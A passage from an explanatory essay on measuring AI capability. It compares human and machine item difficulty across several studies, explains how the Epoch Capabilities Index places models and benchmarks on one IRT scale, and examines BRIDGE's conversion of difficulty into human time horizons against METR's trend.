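Poor human labels would be a more serious explanation for the disagreement. We can test this by using people's results instead of their opinions, as Lalor and colleagues did in 2019. For a sample of items from each of two language tasks, they had answers from 1,000 crowd workers and 1,000 neural networks. They fitted one Rasch model to the people's answers and another to the networks' answers. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.41 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another and at 0.33 for judging film reviews. With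 a more complex type of network, the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.39.

Noise in the human data can't explain why these figures are so low. When the researchers split the crowd workers into two halves and estimated item difficulty separately for each, the estimates correlated at about 0.99, so people agreed almost perfectly on which items were hard. The networks ranked the items differently. They were small and trained for a single task, so the numbers don't carry over to current models. But the design is the cleanest of those discussed here, because the people and the networks attempted the same items, the same formula produced both rankings, and there were plenty of test takers.

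Agreement can also vary a lot between skills. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 people with 240 language models on seven kinds of reasoning about sentences. For transformers, the design today's language models also use, the Pearson correlation between human and machine Rasch difficulties was 0.88 on relations between word meanings, such as a dog being an animal, but only 0.08 on negation. People averaged above 90% on the negation questions, so there was little variation in human difficulty for the models to match.

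These correlations are very imprecise because there were only 15 questions of each kind. For questions about world knowledge, the correlation was 0.52, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost 0 to about 0.8. The correlation also depends on the statistic used. For questions about prepositional phrases, it was 0.48 between Rasch difficulties but 0.86 between the ranks of the pass rates.

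More recent studies have compared difficulty across whole tasks. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings, but it also tested nine language models on the same work as human annotators, such as classifying sentiment, ranking documents by relevance and rating how similar two sentences are. Across 19 combinations of task and language, human and model scores had a rank correlation of 0.52. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.30 for Mistral Small to 0.57 for GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5 at 0.47.

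The correlation of 0.52 is a rough estimate, since each task had only one or two annotators and between 20 and 50 items. With 19 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. Bad answer keys may also account for part of the correlation, because they lower both human and model scores and so make a task look hard for both. Classifying emotions was the hardest task for both the annotators, who scored 45.8%, and GPT-5, which scored 37.5%. But the two annotators agreed on only about half the texts, and the answer key labeled a complaint about a partner who plays games all day as "joy".

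*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and measured agreement both across tasks and within them. The six multiple-choice tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, inferring what characters in a story believe or feel, solving pattern puzzles, and recognizing rotated shapes. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT 5.3 and two of Google's Gemini models. Each model attempted every item at least ten times, with the answer options in a different order each time.

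Across the six tasks, children's and models' average scores were positively correlated, and more strongly for larger models. Even the commercial models matched the children less closely than one random half of the children matched the other, mainly because models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on rotated shapes. With only six tasks, a single unusual one can change the correlation a lot.

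Within each task, the correlations between children's item difficulties and each model's success rates were mostly positive but small. In mathematics, for instance, children had the most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while the hardest items for the models involved counting objects in a picture. A forecaster could therefore have used the children's results to roughly guess which tasks would be hard for models, but not to rank the items within a task.

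### When models judge difficulty themselves

A language model's rating of an item's difficulty is still a judgment, and it can be as far from machine-derived difficulty as a teacher's rating. Asking a model for a rating would, however, take less work than deriving difficulty from machine performance.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 language models to estimate how hard exam questions are for students. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. All the questions had difficulty data based on real students' results, with more than 300 students per question for the medical exam.

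The models' difficulty estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with the student data, even though the models were shown the correct answers. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, while GPT-5, which was better at solving the questions, reached only 0.34. The models tended to underestimate the difficulty for students. The models, especially the more capable ones, also agreed with one another more than with the student data, so their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are right.

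Asking the models to imagine a weaker student didn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues told them to answer as a weak student would, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. Averaging GPT-5's difficulty estimates over several imagined students raised the correlation to 0.47, but the researchers attribute this to noise averaging out rather than to a better understanding of students.

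Each model's difficulty ratings were also poor predictors of its own mistakes. When a question that a model answered wrongly was paired with one it answered correctly, the model had rated the wrongly answered one as harder 56% of the time on average, and 67% of the time for GPT-5. Guessing would give 50%. So a forecaster can't use these ratings in place of machine-derived difficulty.

The same study also estimated machine-derived difficulty by fitting a Rasch model to the 21 models' own answers. The table compares these estimates with the student data.

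| Exam | Correlation with student difficulty | Share of all items that 90% of models solved | Share of the hardest third for students that 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

The correlation on the medical exam is low partly because the exam was so easy for the models. If 19 of 21 models solve an item, its difficulty estimate is based on only two failures, usually by the weakest models in the group. Llama 2 7B, for example, answered 40% of the Cambridge questions correctly, compared with 96% for GPT-5. For most medical items, the machine-derived difficulty ranking therefore reflects the mistakes of a few old, small models.

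Models easily solved many questions on these exams that students found hard, but the reverse was rare. At most 1.3% of items were both among the easiest third for students and missed by more than half of the models. ARC-AGI-3 shows that people can design tasks that are easy for humans and hard for models, but ordinary exams contain very few of them.

### Why the correlations differ

These results range from negative correlations to 0.88, and differences in design explain much of that range. One difference is how the studies measured difficulty for humans. Labels, which record people's opinions of difficulty, mostly gave correlations below 0.3, while people's measured results often gave 0.3 to 0.5. But none of these studies compared labels and human results on the same items with the same models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better human data. Better human data clearly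 isn't enough to close the gap, since the exam study used real students' results and still found correlations below 0.4, and Lalor and colleagues' networks departed from a human ranking that had almost no noise.

The range of difficulty matters more than it might seem. Suppose human and machine difficulty have a correlation of *r* over a broad set of items, and we keep only items whose human difficulty has a fraction *u* of the original spread. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation among the remaining items is

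*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the correlation is 0.8 over the full set, the correlation *r*′ in a subset with a quarter of the spread in human difficulty is only 0.32. People and models haven't changed, but the differences in human difficulty within the subset are small compared with the scatter. Kordi and colleagues' version of MATH has this problem because the leaderboard uses only Level 5 problems, the benchmark's hardest. We can't tell from its low correlation with the number of steps whether people and models would agree that a Level 5 problem is harder than simple arithmetic. Human completion time tracks machine-derived difficulty closely on software tasks, perhaps partly because those tasks take from seconds to many hours.

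A forecaster who wants to know whether models will master biology protocols before network intrusion needs to compare difficulty across domains, not just within them. Tan and colleagues found more agreement across tasks than within them, but they had only six tasks. El Assadi and colleagues had 19 combinations, but they used different scoring rules for different kinds of task, which may account for some of the variation in scores. Kordi and colleagues' dataset is much larger, but it can't be used to compare domains because they fitted each benchmark separately, so the difficulties are not on a common scale.

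Difficulty estimates also depend on which models are tested. Kordi and colleagues took their response matrices from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where most entries are small open models. Their check with random subsets of models shows that the estimates are precise for this population. It can't show that a different population would rank the items in the same order, because every random subset has roughly the same mix of models. The Qwen3 models they used as an outside check, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, were also small compared with frontier models. This outside check compared average accuracy over groups of items, which can fall steadily even if many individual items are in the wrong order.

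Deliberately selecting models can change the difficulty ranking. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding and colleagues (2024) did this in an earlier project, searching for the subset of language models whose ranking best matched human judgments. That ranking's agreement with people is therefore partly a result of the selection. Anyone who uses a published machine-derived ranking should check which models produced it and whether they were chosen to match human judgments.

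### Evidence about frontier models

Forecasters care most about the order in which the next frontier models will master tasks, and none of these designs measures it well. The leaderboard study shows that grade levels and expert ratings predict difficulty poorly for thousands of mostly small open models, but not that they do equally poorly for frontier models, which may already solve the rolling-ball question and most of the other items that look hard in the data. The older studies by Lalor and colleagues and Laverghetta and colleagues tested models even further from the frontier.

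The exam and child studies include strong commercial models, but the tests are too easy for them. GPT-5 scored between 92% and 98% on the four exams. In *LEVANTE-bench*, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item in the analysis right, so Tan and colleagues couldn't calculate a correlation for them. A better test would need items that frontier models solve about half the time, and enough qualified people attempting the same items to measure human difficulty. Collecting such data would be very expensive for tasks that take experts days.

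Some evidence suggests that the order of difficulty for stronger models is closer to the order for people. Lalor and colleagues got higher correlations from their more complex networks, and Tan and colleagues found slightly better agreement within tasks for larger models. Laverghetta and colleagues' transformers matched people better than an older type of network on most skills, though not on world knowledge. If this trend continues, the leaderboard results understate how closely frontier models match the human order of difficulty.

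On the medical exam, by contrast, most of the questions that were hardest for students were easy even for many of the weaker models. The exam tests knowledge that students need years to learn. As models improve, what is hard for them may therefore become more like what is hard for people on reasoning tasks, but remain very different on tasks that test memorized knowledge. A label such as "PhD-level" is a poor basis for predicting when models will solve a task, because it doesn't show whether the task is hard for its reasoning or for the knowledge it requires.

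## How capability indices rate whole benchmarks

A capability index treats each whole benchmark as a single item. This puts very different benchmarks on a common scale, which separate IRT fits can't do. The index uses published scores to estimate one ability for each AI model and one difficulty for each benchmark. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research institute Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They work at Epoch and at Google DeepMind, which funded the project.

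### One difficulty and one slope per benchmark

The formula is the two-parameter IRT model with a benchmark in place of the item:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the AI model's ability (Ho and colleagues call it capability), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The score is the model's average over the whole benchmark, from 0 to 1. Ability and difficulty share one scale, which Epoch AI compares to chess, where players and puzzles both have Elo ratings.

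Ho and colleagues started from a simpler model, in which the score rises in a straight line with ability until it reaches 100%. The S-curve smooths the corners of that line. They fitted both versions, and the two did about equally well, with an R² (the share of the variation in scores that a fit accounts for) of 0.86 for the S-curve and 0.87 for the straight line. The data therefore don't show which shape is right, although the two differ a lot for scores close to 0% or 100%.

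The dataset had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch ran some of the tests itself with a consistent set-up. The other scores came from outside sources, which often used different software around the model. The team dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks so that the benchmarks would have enough models in common.

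The fit then chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. It also applies a small penalty to large values, called regularization, which has a similar effect to the priors in IRT. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as in IRT. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Anchoring the scale to other benchmarks changed the results very little.

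On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The hardest benchmarks had difficulties well above any model's ability.

### Comparing models that share no test

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists two models' scores on both OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school mathematics competition, and the much harder FrontierMath. The table below adds two invented models, A and B, that took only one test each.

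| Model | Index value | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.2 | 58% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 144.1 | 87% | 20% |
| Model A | ? | 60% | not run |
| Model B | ? | not run | 10% |

The index values are on the scale of Epoch's live index. We can place A and B on it as follows:

1. Convert each score to log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). According to the formula, this equals α(*C* − *D*), so on any one benchmark it rises in a straight line with ability.
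2. On OTIS Mock AIME, the log-odds are 0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.90 for GPT-5 mini. A's are 0.41, about 5% of the way from Claude to GPT-5 mini.
3. On FrontierMath, the log-odds are −3.48 for Claude and −1.39 for GPT-5 mini. B's are −2.20, about 61% of the way.
4. A's index value is therefore about 139.5 and B's about 142.2.

B is the stronger model, even though it scored 10% and A scored 60%. The formula predicts that B would score 78% on OTIS Mock AIME. Because the two real models took both benchmarks, we can use their results to express one benchmark's scores in terms of the other's. The full fit does this with all the models at once. It can also link an old benchmark to a new one through a chain of other benchmarks, even if no model has taken both.

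But a single score is a noisy measure of ability. In the same list, Grok-3 mini has an index value of 140.1 and scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, where our ruler predicts only 64%. If OTIS Mock AIME had been its only test, we would have placed it at 142.1, two points too high. The links between benchmarks can also be unreliable. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had run with better software on FrontierMath than on OTIS Mock AIME, the FrontierMath marks and B would both be in the wrong place.

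### From the paper to the live index

Epoch AI has changed the method since the paper was published. The table compares the original method with the current one, which Epoch AI describes in *Methodology* and *Included benchmarks*.

| | Paper | Live index |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 38 | 59 |
| AI models | 179 | 264 |
| Scale | WinoGrande: difficulty 0, slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 |
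| Fit | Least squares | Bayesian, using MCMC |
| Scores a model needs | More than three benchmarks | At least four between 10% and 90% |
| Error bars | How far a value can move before the fit gets 5% worse | 90% credible interval |

The Bayesian fit estimates each benchmark's noise separately, so benchmarks whose scores closely follow the common pattern have more influence on a model's estimated ability. This makes sense if deviations from that pattern are random, but it also reduces the influence of benchmarks that measure an unusual skill.

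Before fitting, Epoch also rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It makes a similar correction for errors in a benchmark, though only for known ones, so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, its easier part. If the highest achievable score is 57%, a model that scores 40% has solved about 70% of the problems it could have solved.

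When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example from runs with different amounts of thinking, Epoch uses the highest. Some scores come from model developers, who may publish only favorable results. Epoch tries to offset this by including scores from its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

As in IRT, each refit can change the estimates, and Epoch AI notes that a model's value may shift slightly even if its own scores have not changed.

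Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. As in IRT, though, the distances depend on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same gain as going from 115 to 130. People's impressions of progress don't settle whether equal distances are equal gains either. When Ho and colleagues included older data, GPT-5 was about 1 unit above GPT-4, and GPT-4 only about 0.6 above GPT-3, yet many people found the step to GPT-5 less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the step feel smaller, or that the estimates for older models are unreliable.

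According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic applied the method to a mix of internal and public benchmarks when it evaluated the risks of Claude Mythos Preview.

### What average scores leave out

IRT requires data on which items each model passed, but many benchmarks publish only an average score. Ho and colleagues used averages so that they could include more benchmarks, covering a wider range of difficulty than earlier IRT studies of language models. An average over hundreds of questions is also much less noisy than a single pass-or-fail result.

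One drawback is that a benchmark's weight depends on whether its makers report one score or several. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and reports a score for each, it gets twice the weight in the fit, even though the models have answered the same questions. The live index, for example, counts FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 as separate benchmarks. They differ in difficulty, so the split adds information, but a model that is unusually good at FrontierMath's style of problem also gets credit for that twice.

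A single difficulty rating also hides how much the tasks inside a benchmark vary in difficulty. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of 130 and half have 170, all with a slope of 0.3. A model with an ability of 140 scores 48%, because it passes nearly all the easy items and almost none of the hard ones. A model with an ability of 160 scores 52%. The index would put the benchmark's difficulty at about 150, although every item is 20 points above or below that level, and the scores would barely distinguish two models whose abilities are 20 points apart.

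The slope recovers some of this information, because a benchmark with a wide mix of easy and hard tasks usually has a shallow slope. In Epoch's example, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, a model needs an ability of about 173 to score 90% on WeirdML and about 156 to do so on ARC-AGI.

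Even with the slope, we can't tell which tasks inside a benchmark are hard. If one of WeirdML's tasks were a good proxy for a dangerous capability, we couldn't use the index to predict when models will solve that task. For this we would need item-level results, which Ho and colleagues recommend collecting.

The paper's benchmarks also use different kinds of scores. Most use the share of correct answers, but one uses average progress through games, another the accuracy of citations, and a third the mean grade for creative writing. The formula treats 50% as the same achievement relative to difficulty on all of them, though there is no obvious reason why half marks for a story should correspond to solving half of a set of mathematics problems.

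### How much a single ability explains

The fit predicts scores on most benchmarks fairly well. The average R² is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These R² values are based on scores already used in the fit, so they measure how well one number per model summarizes known results, not how well the fit forecasts results for new models. Across all scores, the typical error is about 10 percentage points.

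One number works this well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so the common ranking extends well beyond any one subject. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, which is expected because it is calculated from them.

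Benchmark scores agree partly because models improve over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations are higher for benchmarks whose scores cover many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A 2026 model will beat a 2023 model at both chess and chemistry, even if the two skills are largely unrelated. The agreement may be weaker among models released around the same time, which matters to forecasters because they often need to predict how the next model will perform.

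The prediction errors also vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software repairs, Claude models did better than predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models work out where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. A benchmark's difficulty therefore depends partly on which developer's models are tested.

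In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for patterns in models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, so it looks like general ability.

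The second component had positive weights for tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights for tests of vision and FrontierMath's hardest tier. Burnham had trouble describing this combination until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

The component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, so it could partly be noise. Burnham also had to fill in missing scores with those of similar models, which may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are. The result is more convincing because it agrees with the errors on SWE-bench Verified and with what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities.

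Burnham offers two explanations for why the first component is so large. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Past scores would look about the same in both worlds, but forecasts would differ for a task that no developer is working on. Models in a deep world would master it once their general ability was high enough, while those in a contingent world might fail at it for years even as their index values kept rising. Burnham sees the second component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialized training data as stronger evidence.

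Ho and colleagues tested whether developers' priorities distort the index. They estimated models' abilities once from nine recent benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements, and once from ten that those developers don't report. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, while the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large as 0.12, so this isn't clear evidence of distortion. But with so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

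*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single ability with four, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability. But the data included groups of human test takers, who do well on puzzles that are hard for AI models and badly on science questions that are easy for them. One ability can't fit both patterns, so the improvement may be much smaller for AI models alone.

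The four abilities are also hard to identify because only 6% of the possible scores exist. Without extra assumptions (for example, that each new model in a family is probably better than the last), repeated runs of the same fit found different sets of abilities. *ADELE technical blog* notes that earlier studies also disagreed, with one finding three underlying abilities in language models and another finding only one, and attributes the difference to the choice of tests and models.

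This instability supports Ho and colleagues' defence of a single number. They admit that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, but hardly anyone had tried to combine benchmarks in this way, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would be informative. The index ranked models plausibly, predicted most benchmark scores well, and led to estimates of algorithmic progress in line with earlier work. These results are good reasons to use it to measure overall progress, but much weaker reasons to trust it on a particular kind of task, especially one that few of the benchmarks cover.

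The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 to build the separate Cyber index described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The mathematics and software engineering indices keep the benchmark difficulties from the general fit and re-estimate each model's ability from its scores in that domain. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its general ability suggests. The domain indices can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering over the long run, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

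### Why the hardest benchmarks look too hard

Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. Few models have done well on these benchmarks yet, so most scores lie near zero, on the flat part of the S-curve, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the predicted score.

Suppose a model with an index value of 150 scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is about 168 if its slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's, but about 199 if its slope is as shallow as WeirdML's. These estimates are about 30 points apart, one and a half times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Testing a second, weaker model would hardly help us choose between them. A model with an index value of 145 would score 0.7% in the first case and 1.3% in the second, a difference of less than one question on a 100-question benchmark.

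Low scores rule out a low difficulty for a benchmark, but they hardly limit how high its difficulty could be. If the paper's fit predicts 0.1% where the true score is 2%, the squared error is only about 4% of the average squared error across all scores, so correcting it would barely improve the fit. Regularization doesn't reliably help, because although it pulls difficulties towards zero, it also makes slopes shallower, and a shallower slope requires a higher difficulty to produce the same low score.

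The difficulty estimate for a benchmark that models have barely started to solve also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. On an S-curve with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 2% puts the difficulty (the 50% mark) 18 points above the model. If the score instead rose in a straight line, as steeply as the middle of the S-curve, the difficulty would be only 9 points above the model. Both shapes fit the data about equally well, and nobody has been able to check which is right.

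The way people choose benchmarks may add to the bias. Burnham suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them. Such a benchmark may be hard partly because it exposes weaknesses of current models that the next ones won't share. ARC-AGI-3 may be an example, since scores on it rose sharply within about half a year of its release.

Epoch's Bayesian version handles near-zero scores better than least squares did, because it assumes less noise close to 0% and 100% and so gives more weight to the difference between 1% and 4%. But the upper end of the range of plausible difficulties for a new benchmark is still much less certain than the lower end, and the average of that range can be well above the most likely value. Forecasts of when models will reach 50% tend to be too late if they use that average. The estimate improves once a few models score well above zero,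 but by then the benchmark may soon be solved.

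## Converting machine-derived difficulty into human time and expertise

A difficulty of 150 on Epoch's index places a benchmark relative to models and other benchmarks, but not relative to human work. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and translates it into the scores a model would get on familiar tests. People who worry about AI risk usually describe tasks in terms of human effort or expertise, such as a month of research or the work of an expert hacker. To connect such a task to the machine scale, a forecaster needs an anchor, a measure from outside the response matrix that relates difficulty to human work.

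Nguyen and Fithian call this approach capability anchoring. It involves estimating difficulties and abilities from the models' results, finding how difficulty depends on the outside measure, and then expressing each model's ability as the value of that measure at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The anchor is useful only if the outside measure predicts difficulty. Ratings and school grades mostly don't, so the main attempts have used human completion time.

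### From difficulty to minutes

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, wanted to express difficulty in human time without timing people on every new benchmark. They combined METR's original 170 tasks with four other benchmarks: the software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, the hacking challenges of Cybench, machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench), and work tasks from 44 occupations (GDPval). Their method works as follows:

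1. Fit one two-parameter IRT model to the passes and failures on all five benchmarks, which puts every task's difficulty on one scale. METR ran each model several times per task, so a model passes a METR task if it succeeded in at least half of its runs.
2. For METR's tasks, fit a straight line that predicts the logarithm of human time from difficulty.
3. Use that line to convert the difficulty of any other task into a predicted human time.
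4. Convert each model's ability in the same way, which gives its 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task. METR (2026) warns against misreading it as the time the model can work alone.

The line fits METR's tasks well, with an R² of 0.81. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26, so doubling human time corresponds to an increase of 0.85 units, and an eight-hour task is about 7.6 units harder than a one-minute task. Predictions for single tasks are still rough. If the 170 tasks were spread evenly on a log scale from 1 second to 30 hours, an R² of 0.81 would mean a typical error of about a factor of four.

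Some of that error comes from noise in the human times, so even a perfect measure of machine difficulty couldn't predict them exactly. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true task length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within about a factor of four.

The conversion also discards the slope. The typical slope on this scale is 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval's. To succeed 80% of the time, a model needs a horizon about 1.3 times the predicted length of a typical METR task, but 2.8 times that of a typical GDPval task. Liu and colleagues found that the best models reached 80% on METR tasks of up to about 54 minutes, compared with 20 minutes on GDPval. Models can therefore become reliable at one task well before another, even if both convert to "one hour".

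### Tests on other benchmarks

Annotators sorted the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified into four groups by estimated time, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. BRIDGE's median prediction rose from each group to the next, and its predictions matched the groups substantially better than those of the two simpler methods Liu and colleagues tested.

One of these methods converted raw pass rates into time, and its predictions were too short. Uneven coverage would cause this error, because no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) was run on METR's tasks, while many newer ones were run on SWE-bench. The other method had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimate the time from a description of the task. Their estimates were too close together to separate long repairs from short ones well. BRIDGE did better than these methods, but the comparison used annotators' opinions of how long the repairs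 take, not measured times.

Cybench's challenges come from security competitions, and each has a recorded first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. BRIDGE's predictions had an R² of 0.45, and 92.3% of them were between half and twice the first-solve time. Estimates from pass rates were again much too short, and the two language models' estimates were consistently too long.

An R² of 0.45 is modest for predictions that are nearly always within a factor of two. Either a few large misses account for most of the error, or the challenges took people similar amounts of time. In the second case, it is easy to predict times within a factor of two. If errors in log time follow a bell curve, assigning the average time to every challenge would put about 80% of the predictions in that range. BRIDGE still found roughly the right average without using any human times from Cybench.

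The comparison has two other weaknesses. METR's times are averages of individual successful attempts, whereas a first-solve time is the best result among many teams. A method calibrated on METR's times should therefore predict times longer than first-solve times, so its close match with them may mean that it underestimates how long a typical professional would need. Liu and colleagues also left out every challenge that no model solved, because IRT can't reliably estimate the difficulty of such tasks. That was reasonable, but forecasters most need difficulty estimates for tasks of this kind.

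For MLE-bench and GDPval, the researchers could check only whether the predictions were plausible. They split each MLE-bench competition into three tasks, which were submitting a valid entry, beating the median competitor, and winning a medal. The predicted times were longest for medals, mostly between 4 and 64 hours, and much shorter for valid entries. This order is weak evidence that the predictions are right. Any model that wins a medal has also submitted a valid entry, so the medal task can't have more passes than the entry task and was almost bound to look harder.

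On GDPval, the most common predictions were between 4 and 15 minutes. That seems short, since professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks to reflect their real work. Gemini 3 Pro graded the models' answers without seeing an expert's answer, and if it was lenient, the tasks would look easier and therefore quicker than they are. The line may also not apply outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which human time predicted AI success poorly for video understanding and for a broad range of work tasks.

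Little data connects these benchmarks to METR's human times. Of the 14 models with results on METR's tasks, six also had results on SWE-bench Verified, one on Cybench, and none on MLE-bench or GDPval. MLE-bench and GDPval connect to the human times only through other models that were tested on them and on SWE-bench or Cybench. An error in a benchmark's connection to the human times would shift every time predicted for its tasks.

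Liu and colleagues tested whether gaps in the data matter. Their response matrix had results for 51% of the possible pairs of model and task. They deleted some of these at random, refitted the model, and compared the new difficulties with the original ones:

| Share of results deleted | Rank correlation of difficulties | Rank correlation of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 30% | 0.987 | 0.996 |
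| 50% | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| 70% | 0.942 | 0.980 |

The estimates are clearly robust to random gaps, but the real gaps depend on the benchmark and on when a model came out. Random deletion instead thins all benchmarks and model generations about equally. A harder test would delete the SWE-bench results of some of the six linking models and check how much the predicted times change. Rank correlations also can't detect stretching in part of the scale, which would change the predicted times but not their order.

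### How far BRIDGE confirms METR's trend

Liu and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every six months. This result is only partly independent of METR's exponential trend, although they present it as independent validation without human time annotations. They needed no new human times for the other four benchmarks, but their time scale depends on METR's. The lay summary of *BRIDGE* more accurately describes the method as using a small set of tasks with known human times to translate difficulty into time. Any bias in METR's human times therefore carries over to every prediction. There is little to correct that bias for long tasks, because METR (2026) reports that people had actually completed only 6 of the 14 tasks in that suite rated at eight hours or more.

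The argument that difficulty is linear in log human time also relies on METR's findings. Ability in IRT is on a log scale, so if capability grows exponentially, ability rises linearly over time. METR found that the logarithm of the time horizon also rises linearly over time. Ability should therefore be linear in log human time, and so should difficulty, which is on the same scale. But this argument would work for any quantity that rose steadily over the same years, so the R² of 0.81 is much better evidence for a linear relationship than the argument.

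*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a separate argument that doesn't depend on METR's trend. It treats an attempt as a contest between an AI model and a task, where the odds of winning depend on the ratio of their strengths. If the task's strength is a power of its duration, the chance of success follows an S-curve in log time. This would explain a straight-line relationship between difficulty and log time, though real tasks depart from it. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task's difficulty is little help in telling whether it takes 3 minutes or 25.

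Nguyen and Fithian also found that the two approaches agree closely when they use the same data. They took the abilities from an IRT fit to METR's results and rescaled them linearly to match log time horizons. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996. BRIDGE was therefore likely to agree with METR's trend for the older models, whose METR results it used. The new evidence is that later models, which BRIDGE assessed only on other benchmarks, kept improving exponentially.

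BRIDGE's rates and levels differ from METR's more than the word "reproduce" in the paper's abstract suggests. This table compares BRIDGE's estimates with those METR made on its original tasks and on the larger suite it introduced in January 2026. The horizons in METR's rows are for Claude Opus 4.5, which also ranks highest under BRIDGE.

| | Doubling time | Best model's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
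| BRIDGE | about 6 months | about 2 hours |
| METR, 170 tasks | 196 days since 2019, 165 since 2023, 109 since 2024 | 289 minutes |
| METR, 228 tasks | 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023, 89 since 2024 | 320 minutes |

BRIDGE used the 170 tasks, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. BRIDGE's doubling time of six months agrees with METR's trend since 2019, but METR's trend since 2024 is much faster. BRIDGE's estimate of two hours is barely inside METR's 95% interval on the old suite (110 to 1,268 minutes) and below the interval on the new one (170 to 729 minutes).

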